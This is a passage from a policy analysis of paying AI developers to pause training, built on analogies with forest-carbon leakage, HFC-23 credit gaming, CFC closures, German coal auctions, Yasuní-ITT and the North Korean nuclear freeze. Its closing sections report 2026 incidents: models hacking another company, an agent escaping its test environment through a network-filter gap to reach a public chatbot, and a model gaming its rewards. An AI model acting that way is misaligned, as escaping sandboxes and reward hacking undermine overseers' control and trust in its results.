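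Economists therefore estimate market leakage with models of supply and demand. *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design* (Filewod and McCarney, 2023) reviews the methods and finds no "perfect ruler". Trade records can show that one region's harvest rose as another's fell, but not that the fall caused the rise. Models can isolate a project's effect, but small changes in their assumptions can alter the result substantially.

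### The elasticity formula

The best-known formula comes from Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*. If all the forests hold the same amount of carbon per unit of timber, and buyers don't mind which forest their timber comes from, then

market leakage = *e* ÷ [*e* − *E* × (1 + *φ*)]

Here *e* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%. *E* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases for the same price rise, and it is negative. *φ* is the output of the protected forest divided by the output of all other forests.

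Suppose the protected forest used to supply 10 units of timber and other forests supply 100, so *φ* is 0.1. Let *e* be 1 and *E* be −1. Protection leaves the market 10 units short, and the price rises by about 4.8%. Other owners then supply 4.8 more units, and buyers purchase 5.2 fewer. Leakage is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.1), or about 48%.

If the timber is unusual and buyers seek only half of the lost supply elsewhere, leakage falls to about 24%. Leakage doubles if the other forests lose twice as much carbon for each unit of timber. It is also proportionally higher for small projects. With the same elasticities, it is 50% for a tiny forest but 33% for one that supplied half the market. This contradicts the common argument that a small project's effect on the market can be ignored.

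Murray and colleagues checked the formula against the US government's sharp restrictions on logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest in the 1990s. An earlier study by Wear and Murray estimated that federal harvests in the West fell by about 2.1 billion board feet a year, and that private owners in the region replaced 43% of this. Including the rest of the United States raises the figure to 58%, and adding Canada raises it to 84%. The formula gives 87%, because lumber buyers hardly responded to the price (*E* was −0.06). A study limited to the region would have found only about half of the leakage.

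### Estimates for forests

The 84% refers to lumber, not carbon. Murray (2019) explained that he started the work on carbon because he realised that people might use the lumber study as a proxy for it. The figure for carbon can be very different, because logging releases less carbon when it moves from dense old forest to younger forest and more when it moves the other way.

Production can also move without any forest loss. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, simulated the Amazon Soy Moratorium, under which traders refuse soybeans from recently cleared land. In the simulation, additional clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset about half of the clearing avoided. Very little clearing moved abroad, because the replacement soybeans came mostly from existing farmland in the United States.

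*A Global Assessment of Regional Forest Carbon Leakage* uses a world timber model that follows several types of forest over decades. Its estimates of leakage from ending logging are much lower than those in older studies.

| Source | What stops | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Logging of old forest, Pacific Northwest | 16% of carbon |
| Murray and colleagues | Logging of mature forest, south-central US | 68% of carbon |
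| Murray and colleagues | Clearing for farms with no later logging, Lake States | Over 90% of carbon |
| Filewod and McCarney (review) | Logging in developed countries | Typically at least 70–80% |
| Villoria and colleagues | Clearing for soy, Brazil | 53% within Brazil, about 3% abroad |
| *A Global Assessment of Regional Forest Carbon Leakage* | Logging, by type of forest | 5–33% of harvest on average |

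With a range this wide, buyers have no standard figure to use. Filewod and McCarney conclude that estimates do not transfer easily from one project to another, even within forestry. The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought* uses the new global modelling, which the charity led, to argue that leakage is often lower than people had believed. Both the high and the low estimates come from timber-market models, so the disagreement is partly about assumptions that nobody can check directly.

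Low leakage can also mean that a project had little effect. If an owner was never going to log a forest, protecting it doesn't reduce the timber supply, so nobody has a reason to cut more elsewhere. Filewod and McCarney warn that this may explain some of the low estimates for farmland, since the projects often use land that farmers barely needed. *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation* makes a similar point in support of forest payments, arguing that fears of massive international leakage are exaggerated because governments would first protect land that is poor for farming. A contract not to carry out an AI training run that was never going to happen would likewise cause no leakage.

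Additionality does not rule out leakage. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) uses a model of a whole economy to show that even fully additional projects can raise total emissions by changing other prices. In other cases, additionality accounting gives projects too little credit.

### What crediting rules deduct

Carbon standards usually handle market leakage by subtracting a percentage from a project's credits. Filewod and McCarney found that the main forest methods allowed deductions ranging from a minimum of 10% or 20% to a maximum of 70%, and that the projects they sampled usually chose the minimum. They also cite a study of 68 projects to prevent forest loss, in which 26 claimed no leakage and 28 others deducted a median of 6%.

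One project in British Columbia issued credits for reducing lumber output and deducted about 11% for production moving elsewhere. The elasticity formula puts the deduction at 69%. If that is right, the project sold 89 credits for every 31 tonnes it saved. The formula is imprecise, since changing the elasticities by a quarter gives estimates from 58% to 78%, but even the lowest estimate is about five times what the project deducted.

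Sellers can also leave out part of the market when they calculate leakage. One project expected that 87% of the output it gave up would have been exported, and excluded that share from the calculation. A draft standard for carbon credits under the Paris Agreement, UNFCCC's *Addressing leakage in mechanism methodologies*, would end this practice by requiring projects to count leakage across borders. Crediting a whole province or country captures activity that moves within it, but NewClimate Institute (2018) notes that global leakage remains a problem.

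Some registries now use more specific figures. ACR, an American registry, takes its leakage deductions for six types of US forest from the global timber modelling. Leakage in that model rises with enrolment, so ACR assumes that owners enrol 5% of eligible land, although the current share is about 3%. In Murray's formula, leakage falls as enrolment rises, so the effect of a programme's size on leakage is unsettled.

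### Work that a paused developer can move

Direct leakage in AI would go through a developer's partners and suppliers, or into work that a contract does not cover. Lifland and colleagues consider a strict rule requiring a company to use all its compute to serve outside customers. A company could prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the rule took effect. It could also have another company produce the data, or run the reinforcement-learning attempts, and send back the results. They propose banning the company from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

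An auditor has a reasonable chance of finding such arrangements, because the buyer knows whose contracts and payments to examine. Market leakage is harder to control, because the companies that cause it have made no commitments to the buyer.

### Customers, chips and staff

The elasticity formula gives a rough estimate of how much of a developer's supply rivals might replace if it left the market altogether. Suppose the developer supplied a quarter of all AI services, so that *φ* is one-third, and suppose *E* is −1. Rivals would replace 13% of its supply if they were short of chips and *e* was 0.2, and 60% if they could expand easily and *e* was 2.

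A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models, so at first it withdraws nothing from the market. Customers have a reason to leave only when a rival offers something better, so market leakage would probably start low and grow as the pause went on. In forestry, leakage can instead fall over time. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites an American analysis of tree planting in which leakage falls from 39% in the first two decades to 24% later.

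Customers can also move to a rival without causing any new training, just as soybean production moved to existing American farmland, because the rival may serve them with a model it already has. Their money would cause leakage only if the rival spent it on training it could not otherwise have afforded.

Training can move to other developers more directly through chips. If a paused developer cancels its lease on a data centre, another developer can rent the same chips the next day, and nearly all of the forgone computation may go ahead. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use the freed compute for customers or safety research, which would prevent rivals from using it. US export controls already leave Chinese developers with far less computing power (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so they would probably take over fewer American chips than American rivals would.

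A rival that hires researchers who leave during a pause gets their labor and may also learn which methods the leader tried and which ones failed. A buyer could therefore lose more by letting a research team break up than by paying its salaries through the pause.

OpenAI's pause in July 2026 is a poor test of whether rivals speed up when one developer pauses. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model that summer, but it must have planned and trained most or all of the model before it could react to the pause. A response would appear first in chip orders and internal training schedules, and only months later in new models.

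### When followers learn from the leader

Protecting one forest rarely makes it harder to clear another. But Murray and colleagues found slightly negative leakage, about −4%, in the American Corn Belt, perhaps because higher timber prices encouraged owners elsewhere to manage their forests better. In AI, negative leakage could be much larger if, as Lifland and colleagues argue, followers depend on what they learn or steal from the leaders.

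Trailing developers can learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by adopting methods the leaders discovered. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the United States leads China by about 4–8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted.

Those two estimates imply a large slowdown. A follower moving at the leader's usual pace would close a gap of 4–8 months in 4–8 months, so taking 12 months means moving at one-third to two-thirds of that pace. The follower might use as many chips as before but learn less from them, in which case counting training runs would not reveal the slowdown. Forest researchers have a similar problem. According to *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry*, the amount of logging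 that moves is a poor guide to the amount of carbon lost.

Lifland and colleagues also argue that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined government, so in a faster race China might steal each new capability soon after it appears. They argue that pausing while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once the most powerful systems arrive. If China came close to overtaking the United States, American developers could speed up again.

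The opposing view is that if some developers pause, others will overtake them. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear ceding the frontier to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" despite their shortage of computing power. MTS Live's *America First*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the dependence argument, also points out that American labs have built techniques from Chinese labs into their own models. If ideas flow both ways, Chinese developers would have more than copies of American models to draw on during an American pause.

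Both sides could be right about different stages of a pause. A follower can copy a leader only up to the leader's level. It may depend heavily on American models while it is behind, progress slowly as it runs out of things to learn from them, and still pass them if the pause lasts long enough. The year in Lifland's estimate is a limit on how long American restraint alone can keep the frontier from advancing.

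Followers could also distill a stronger model if the leader stops training but releases one it had kept private. MTS Live raises the reverse possibility, that American labs could slow their releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That might hold back distillation, but a buyer would not get the reduction in training it had paid for, and the unreleased models could still be stolen.

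### Evidence that would settle the question

MTS Live calls its own case speculative and states that supporting it would require knowing what share of a non-American model's capabilities comes from public American models. A developer could estimate this share by training two versions of the same model, one with outputs from American models in its training data and one without, and comparing their scores. The test would not capture what the developer had learned from published methods, and only a developer with plenty of spare compute could run it at full scale.

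A cheaper approach is to measure how followers' progress changes when their access to the leaders' models changes. Suppose a Chinese developer's models gain two points a month on a capability index while American companies keep releasing new models. The American companies then go six months without a release or block the accounts used for distillation. If the developer's gains fall to one point a month, half of its progress probably came from the leaders. If they stay at two, that would be evidence against the dependence argument. Researchers would have to allow for other changes over the same months, especially in the developer's supply of chips.

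Commercial records are useful for detecting market leakage. Cloud providers know who rents the chips that a paused developer gives up, and payment data can show where its customers go. Comparing a rival's training budget from before the pause with what it spent afterwards would show whether it sped up. An agreement could require participants to give these records to an auditor, but the rivals that matter most may be outside the agreement.

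### Paying one developer, one country or the whole frontier

The delay a buyer gets depends mainly on the strongest developer it leaves out. Suppose that developer is *g* months behind the frontier, and during the pause it advances at *s* times the frontier's normal pace. For a pause of *T* months,

delay at the end of the pause = *g* + (1 − *s*) × *T*, up to a maximum of *T*

In this example, the paid developers pause for 12 months. The leader's closest rival is in the same country and two months behind. The best foreign developer is six months behind, and the best developer outside the leading group is 12 months behind. The table shows the delay in months under three assumptions about the strongest unpaid developer: it slows to half speed because it depends on the leaders, continues at full speed, or goes 25% faster because it gains customers and staff.

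| Developers paid | Lag of the strongest unpaid developer | Half speed | Full speed | 25% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 2 | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| All in the leader's country | 6 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| All near the frontier | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

At full speed, paying only the leader delays the frontier by two months out of 12, a leakage of 83%. Paying every developer in the country reduces leakage to 50%, and paying everyone near the frontier reduces it to zero. The −1 means the frontier ends the year a month further ahead than it would have without the deal. The half-speed column probably overstates the delay in the first row, since a rival two months behind the leader is likely to have strong research of its own.

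A longer pause helps only if followers depend on the leaders. If the buyer pays all the developers in the country to pause for 24 months instead of 12, the delay rises from 12 months to 18 when followers advance at half speed during the pause, but stays at six months when they advance at full speed.

In Villoria's simulations, each extension of coverage reduces leakage within Brazil a little, from 53% to 47% and then 43% as the share of forest under the rules rises from 10% to 13% and 15%. With AI developers, the gains come in jumps. Suppose the country has four leading developers, each charging $10 billion for the year, and the other three are all about two months behind the leader. Paying the leader and two of the others costs $30 billion but buys only two months of delay if the fourth works at full speed. Paying the fourth as well adds another four months.

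Suppose three foreign developers near the frontier could also be signed at the same price. If the strongest of them runs at full speed without American models to learn from, signing all three for another $30 billion raises the delay from six months to 12. If it slows to half speed, the same $30 billion adds no delay in the first year, because the domestic deal has already delayed the frontier by the full 12 months. A buyer would have good reason to pay for the research on how much foreign developers depend on American models before signing the foreign contracts.

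Covering more of the leading companies creates a political problem. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest developers could entrench them while smaller companies are trying to catch up. Payments could add to this worry because they would give the largest developers money to spend once the pause ended.

A buyer who cannot sign foreign developers could instead let the domestic ones resume when an unpaid developer comes within, say, two months of the frontier. If the gap starts at six months, a follower moving at half speed would reach that point after eight months, and one moving at full speed after four. The buyer would then stop paying, so a wrong guess about dependence would cost it less. However, someone would need to measure the follower's best model, released or not, and the paid developers would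 have a reason to exaggerate how close it had come.

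## Cases of paying industrial and nuclear producers to stop

Frontier developers have more in common with chemical manufacturers, power companies and governments than with small landholders. In the five cases below, buyers paid or offered to pay such organizations to stop or limit something harmful. The cases were not chosen at random, and several are famous because they went wrong. No one measured what would have happened without the money. The cases therefore show how a deal can fail or hold, but not how often.

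### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned carbon credits, which they sold to governments and companies in richer countries. Some of the most profitable projects were at factories making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Making HCFC-22 produces a waste gas, HFC-23, and the rules treated one tonne of this gas as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, 19 projects earned more than 540 million credits for destroying the gas, about a third of the mechanism's total supply.

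Factories in developing countries had previously released all their HFC-23 and had no other reason to destroy it, so the destruction was probably additional, but buyers of credits paid far more than it cost. In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, Wara (2008) calculates that making one kilogram of refrigerant also produces about 30 grams of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying that gas earned €3.51 and cost about €0.09. The refrigerant sold for about €1.60, so a factory could earn twice as much from its waste as from its product. Wara puts the direct cost of destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries at about $31 million a year, whereas buyers of credits were likely to pay between €250 million and €750 million.

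A buyer of AI restraint would create the same incentive if it paid more for an unused chip-hour than it costs to rent one. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and the buyer pays $3 for each hour it sits idle, a developer can rent more chips, leave them idle and keep the difference.

The regulators saw this danger, so they admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. They also limited each factory's credits to its highest past output multiplied by its lowest past waste rate or 3%, whichever was lower. But they announced the programme in 2003, while the baseline period was still running. A factory that made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant with 1.5% waste could earn about 1.8 million credits a year. If it raised output to 12,000 tonnes and had reported 3% waste throughout the baseline period, it could earn 4.2 million.

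Wara found signs that factories had done both. Participants raised output 50% above its baseline level, whereas analysts had predicted a 33% rise. Their average reported waste rate was 2.99%, just under the ceiling, although the American company DuPont had achieved 1.3%. He calls the evidence circumstantial because the factories may have been responding to demand for refrigerant.

Later evidence is stronger because it compares the same factories under different incentives. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, reported that one factory sharply reduced or stopped refrigerant production once it reached its crediting limit.

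### What happened when Russian plants dropped the limits

The clearest evidence comes from Joint Implementation, a second Kyoto scheme, which covered countries with their own emission targets. Two Russian chemical plants earned 54 million credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases. Two of their three projects began with limits like those of the Clean Development Mechanism. In June 2011 the plants switched to a method without limits and backdated it to January 2010. Credits still sold for more than €10 each at the time.

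*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that waste rose abruptly to unprecedented levels in the same quarter. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than higher production. At one plant, waste sulphur hexafluoride reached 16.9% of useful output, compared with 2% before the plant could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28–33 million credits were excess, or 66–79% of those issued while no limits applied.

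Auditors did not stop this. One auditing firm confirmed the original project documents, which stated that the plants already destroyed some of their HFC-23, and another confirmed revised documents stating that they had destroyed none. The second firm also accepted reports in which a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it had generated. An AI developer paid not to train could similarly adjust whichever quantity the contract rewards. If the buyer paid for each cancelled training run, for example, the developer could divide one planned run into three.

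### Did the credits balance out?

Regulators eventually lowered the default waste rate in the Clean Development Mechanism from 3% to 1%. Starting in December 2012, New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

Munnings and colleagues argue that the bans took account of excess credits but not of HFC-23 that factories destroyed without credit. This uncredited destruction arose because a factory's limit stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew. Suppose a factory would have produced 90 tonnes of HFC-23 in the first year without the scheme, but had inflated its limit to 100. It receives credit for 10 tonnes too many. Suppose that a few years later it would have produced 110 tonnes. It then destroys 10 tonnes without credit, and the two errors cancel out.

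In the middle scenario for 12 factories, the excess credits cover 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23, and the factories destroy 5,941 tonnes without credit. But this balance depends heavily on how fast emissions would have grown. Slow growth gives a net increase in emissions equivalent to about 118 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and fast growth gives a net decrease of 503 million. The fast scenario is hard to accept because it uses a growth forecast that includes new factories to estimate emissions from existing ones.

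Factories were willing to destroy gas without credit because it cost them little. A fixed baseline would also become strict in AI, because compute grows much faster than refrigerant production did. But a developer would lose far more than the factories did by holding back training without payment, so it would be more likely to leave the scheme.

The credits for most of these factories ended in 2013 or 2014. China then began its own programme and reported that it had destroyed 99% of its HFC-23 by 2018, which would have left emissions of about 300 tonnes a year. In *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) used air samples from a South Korean island to estimate that emissions from eastern China alone rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019. They suspect that known factories destroyed less than they reported. Some of those factories had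 never sold credits, so the rise does not prove that the former sellers stopped destroying the gas.

The discrepancy between measured and reported emissions has narrowed since 2019 but remains large. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) puts global emissions in 2023 at 14,200 tonnes, less than a fifth of which was reported. The two had agreed closely for about 20 years before 2015.

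### Closing China's CFC factories

One alternative Wara considers is paying the cost of stopping instead of the value of a credit. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, already worked this way. Industrialised countries financed a Multilateral Fund, which helped developing countries pay to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the layer. China, the largest producer, joined the treaty in 1991, a year after its members agreed to create the fund.

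The fund's early projects in China paid individual companies. The World Bank, which managed the money, describes this approach as slow and costly (World Bank 2014), and it gave the government no control over national output. From 1997 the programme covered whole industries. Each year companies bid for contracts to phase out production or use, and the bids with the lowest cost per kilogram won. Payments depended on results, and inspectors verified that companies had dismantled their old equipment.

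China closed its last six CFC factories on 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the Montreal Protocol required it. The treaty's Multilateral Fund gave China's phase-out programme $440 million, including about $150 million for closing CFC production. The whole programme ended more than 100,000 tonnes of production and 110,000 tonnes of use of ozone-depleting substances.

It is difficult to say how much of this was additional. Once China joined the treaty, it had to end CFC production by 2010 whether or not a particular factory received a grant. The money may have mattered most in persuading China to join. China also had national production quotas, so a factory could not legally expand to replace one that had closed. An auction among AI developers would need a similar cap on total training, because otherwise the losing bidders could do the training that the winners gave up.

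### The return of CFC-11

In May 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling only half as fast as it had before 2013. The change implied about 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that the Environmental Investigation Agency then bought and tested chemical samples in China and found foam makers using CFC-11. The agency suggested that stricter building standards and the phase-out of a substitute had raised the substitute's price, so manufacturers secretly went back to the banned chemical. Many of them were small, which made them hard to police.

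The Chinese delegation at first called the agency's accusations baseless. Inspectors then visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, as well as two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes, less than 0.25% of one year's extra emissions. In November 2018 China acknowledged that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". It ran a second inspection campaign with portable detectors the following summer. According to idw, a science news service, the authorities also reported arrests, seizures and demolished factories.

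Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Most of what remained would have come from old foam and equipment. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) conclude in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11* that the ozone layer's recovery has probably not been substantially delayed. But they estimate that foam and other products in eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and much of that gas will eventually leak out.

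Nothing in Yang's account suggests that the factories paid to close had reopened. An auditor who checked only those factories would have found full compliance while illegal producers supplied their former customers. Scientists noticed the illegal production because CFC-11 from any source mixes into the same atmosphere, where distant stations can measure it. A secret training run has no effect that such stations could measure, so a buyer of AI restraint would have more trouble detecting training outside its contracts.

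In a later deal, the fund agreed to pay up to $385 million to end China's production of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced CFCs, and to retire unused capacity, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. China also had to ensure that the paid plants did not switch to making HCFCs as industrial raw material, a use the treaty does not limit. Retiring an idle production line prevents no emissions at first, but it stops the line from replacing one that closes. A buyer might pay for idle data centres for the same reason, as long as it counted them separately from training it had prevented.

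### Compensation for German coal plants

Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. Many companies owned plants that burned hard coal, so the government used reverse auctions to set the payments for closing them. Two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned most of the plants that burned lignite, a softer and dirtier coal, so the government negotiated with them and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

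The first auction, in 2020, attracted more bids than the government needed. Winners offered to close 4,788 megawatts of capacity for a total of €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt. Winning bids ranged from about €6,000 to €150,000 per megawatt. In the second auction, some owners bid zero. The third attracted too few bids to meet its target, and winning bids reached the legal maximum of €155,000.

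Bidding kept the price down only while enough owners competed. The law also put pressure on owners, because the maximum price fell over time and plants that remained after the auctions faced closure without compensation. An owner that held out for more money could therefore end up with nothing. A government could likewise combine payments to AI developers with a later legal limit on training, but a philanthropist could not threaten to impose such a limit.

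The first winners included Moorburg in Hamburg, which opened in 2015 and was one of the newest coal plants in the country. Critics argued that cheap renewable power and the price of carbon allowances were already making coal plants lose money, so the government was paying for closures that the market would have brought about anyway. The low bids fit this explanation. The government paid each winner the amount it had bid, so owners that bid zero cost it nothing.

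The argument became harder to settle in 2022, when Russia cut gas supplies, power prices soared and coal became profitable again. The Heyden plant had won compensation in the first auction, but the grid operator had kept it in reserve, and it returned to the market that August. A plant that looked certain to close in 2020 might have earned large profits two years later. Similarly, an AI developer short of money or chips might look unlikely to train when it signs a contract, then find an investor a few months later.

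The lignite payments led to the same dispute on a larger scale. The European Commission, which polices government subsidies, opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted that companies needed compensation for profits they might lose far into the future. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 instead of 2038 for the same €2.6 billion, and the Commission approved the payment in 2023.

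The government's payment to LEAG would include about €1.2 billion for costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers. LEAG would receive up to €550 million more only if later market conditions showed that its plants would have been profitable enough to keep running. A contract with an AI developer could similarly hold back part of the price until chip deliveries and financing showed whether the training run could have gone ahead. This works better for power plants because electricity and carbon prices are public, while a developer's profit from a model it never trained is largely guesswork.

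Closing a plant also frees carbon allowances, which other European polluters can then buy. The German law therefore provides for the government to cancel allowances, although the effect depends on how many it cancels and how supply in the European market adjusts. Pausing AI training would similarly free chips that other developers could use.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, lies above the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) oil fields. In 2007, President Rafael Correa offered to leave their estimated 846 million barrels in the ground if other countries paid Ecuador about half the revenue it would lose. His government asked for $3.6 billion over 13 years. It calculated that burning the oil would release about 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price was just under $9 a tonne, or a little over $4 a barrel.

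The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund in 2010 to receive the money, which Ecuador would spend largely on renewable energy. Donors received certificates that entitled them to a refund if Ecuador drilled. This gave them some protection, but the refund would have depended on a government that had already broken its promise not to drill.

By August 2013 only $13.3 million had reached the fund, less than 0.4% of the target, though donors had pledged more. Correa ended the offer and blamed the rest of the world. His critics replied that he had deterred donors by preparing to drill while he asked for money. Germany was one of the most promising donors, but its development minister had refused to contribute directly, partly because other countries might then demand payment for leaving their own oil in the ground. Each potential donor could also hope that others would pay, as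 in Harstad's model of conservation.

The state oil company began production in 2016, so the seller's threat had been real. But a new government or a lower oil price could still have kept the oil in the ground without payment. Even if the deal had been fully funded, other oil producers would have replaced some of the lost supply (market leakage).

In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop production in the fields, with no promise of foreign compensation. The government estimated the lost revenue at about $1.2 billion a year. The Constitutional Court had allowed one year to wind down production, but at the deadline in August 2024 the government closed the first of 247 wells and said the work would take until 2029.

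The initiative failed mainly because the buyers never raised the money. A coalition paying AI developers would have less time to raise it, since a developer would not wait six years. It would do better to collect binding commitments before announcing an offer, which would also give developers less time to prepare training runs that they could be paid to cancel. The referendum supports the narrower conclusion that a political decision to stop can survive without compensation, but still has to overcome the revenue, equipment and jobs that accumulate once production has begun.

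### North Korea's nuclear freeze

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, and it was building two much larger ones. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October with the United States, it froze all three reactors, along with the plants that made their fuel and extracted plutonium from it. It also left in storage about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

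In return, an international consortium promised to build two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It also promised steps towards normal diplomatic relations. The United States eventually contributed about $400 million to the consortium, mostly for oil. South Korea and Japan paid nearly all of the roughly $1.5 billion that the consortium spent on the reactors.

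The freeze was easy to check at the sites it named. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at Yongbyon, where they sealed equipment and watched it with cameras, but they did not have free access to the rest of the country. When the United States suspected in 1998 that an underground site at Kumchang-ri was part of the nuclear programme, arranging a visit took months of negotiation. American inspectors went in May 1999, after the United States had agreed to send food aid, and found empty tunnels.

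Both sides fell behind on their commitments. Oil deliveries were sometimes late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment, a route to a bomb that did not need the frozen reactors. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and reported that it had admitted to the programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and by the end of the year North Korea had removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. It then restarted the small reactor, extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

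The speed of the restart suggests that the freeze had prevented eight years of activity that would otherwise have happened. Some of its effect also lasted after the agreement ended, because North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced far more plutonium than the one it restarted. Critics reply that the deal gave North Korea fuel and time while it developed another method. Both accounts are plausible, because a freeze can stop the activity it covers while the party being paid still gets closer to its goal.

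A developer whose contract stopped only pretraining could similarly use reinforcement learning as a second route. The contract would have to cover the capability the buyer fears, however the developer might reach it, and let inspectors investigate undeclared sites without negotiating access each time. The stored fuel rods also show why it matters what a seller keeps. A paused developer that still had its chips, data and half-trained model could resume within days of a dispute.

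### The five cases against the five conditions

The entries on additionality are judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Additionality | Baseline | Leakage | Verification | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 credits | High for destroying the gas, none for extra gas made to earn credits | Sellers could raise it | Not measured | Plant records, with serious audit failures in Russia | Measured emissions in eastern China rose after the credits ended |
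| Chinese CFC closures | Unclear, because the treaty also required closure | Existing production and use | Illegal producers supplied foam makers | Good at closed plants; air measurements revealed illegal output | Illegal production appeared after 2012, then declined |
| German coal | Disputed, and changed with energy prices | Auctions had none; part of LEAG's payment depends on later profitability | Other polluters could use freed allowances | Easy | Mostly lasting, but some plants returned in 2022 |
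| Yasuní-ITT | Ecuador drilled when the money did not arrive | Estimated oil reserves | Likely through the oil market | Easy | Offer lasted six years; voters later chose to stop |
| Agreed Framework | Probably high for plutonium | Known reactors and construction plans | Seller moved to uranium enrichment | Strong at named sites, weak elsewhere | Eight years, though the larger reactors stayed unfinished |

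## Training pauses by AI developers in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026 without being paid to. These pauses are the most direct evidence of how much restraint leading developers show without payment, and therefore of how much a buyer should avoid paying for.

### OpenAI in August and September

OpenAI had delayed model releases before. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and held GPT-4 back for seven months of testing. But as mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* points out, it had never before paused training over safety.

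OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. OpenAI then halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

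OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August, disclosing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could test safeguards and study the models' behaviour. OpenAI had also stopped many Astra workloads until engineers could move them to more secure systems. It cited the July incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It wanted its monitoring, security and alignment work (making models behave as intended) to stay ahead of the models' capabilities.

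The second pause came a month later. On 20 September an AI agent used a gap in its test environment's network filtering to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI reported this on 25 September and said it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, and any internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and other products kept running. According to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026), the company would abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment work.

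On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It had built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack them. OpenAI's help pages describe how the company monitors customers' requests to Astra, which implies that customers can now use Astra itself.

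### Anthropic from February to November

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause training. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost.

Anthropic slowed parts of its work several times in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company discarded three days of training in February because a model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes for about a month to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Engineers found problems in more than 10% of the environments during the freeze. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

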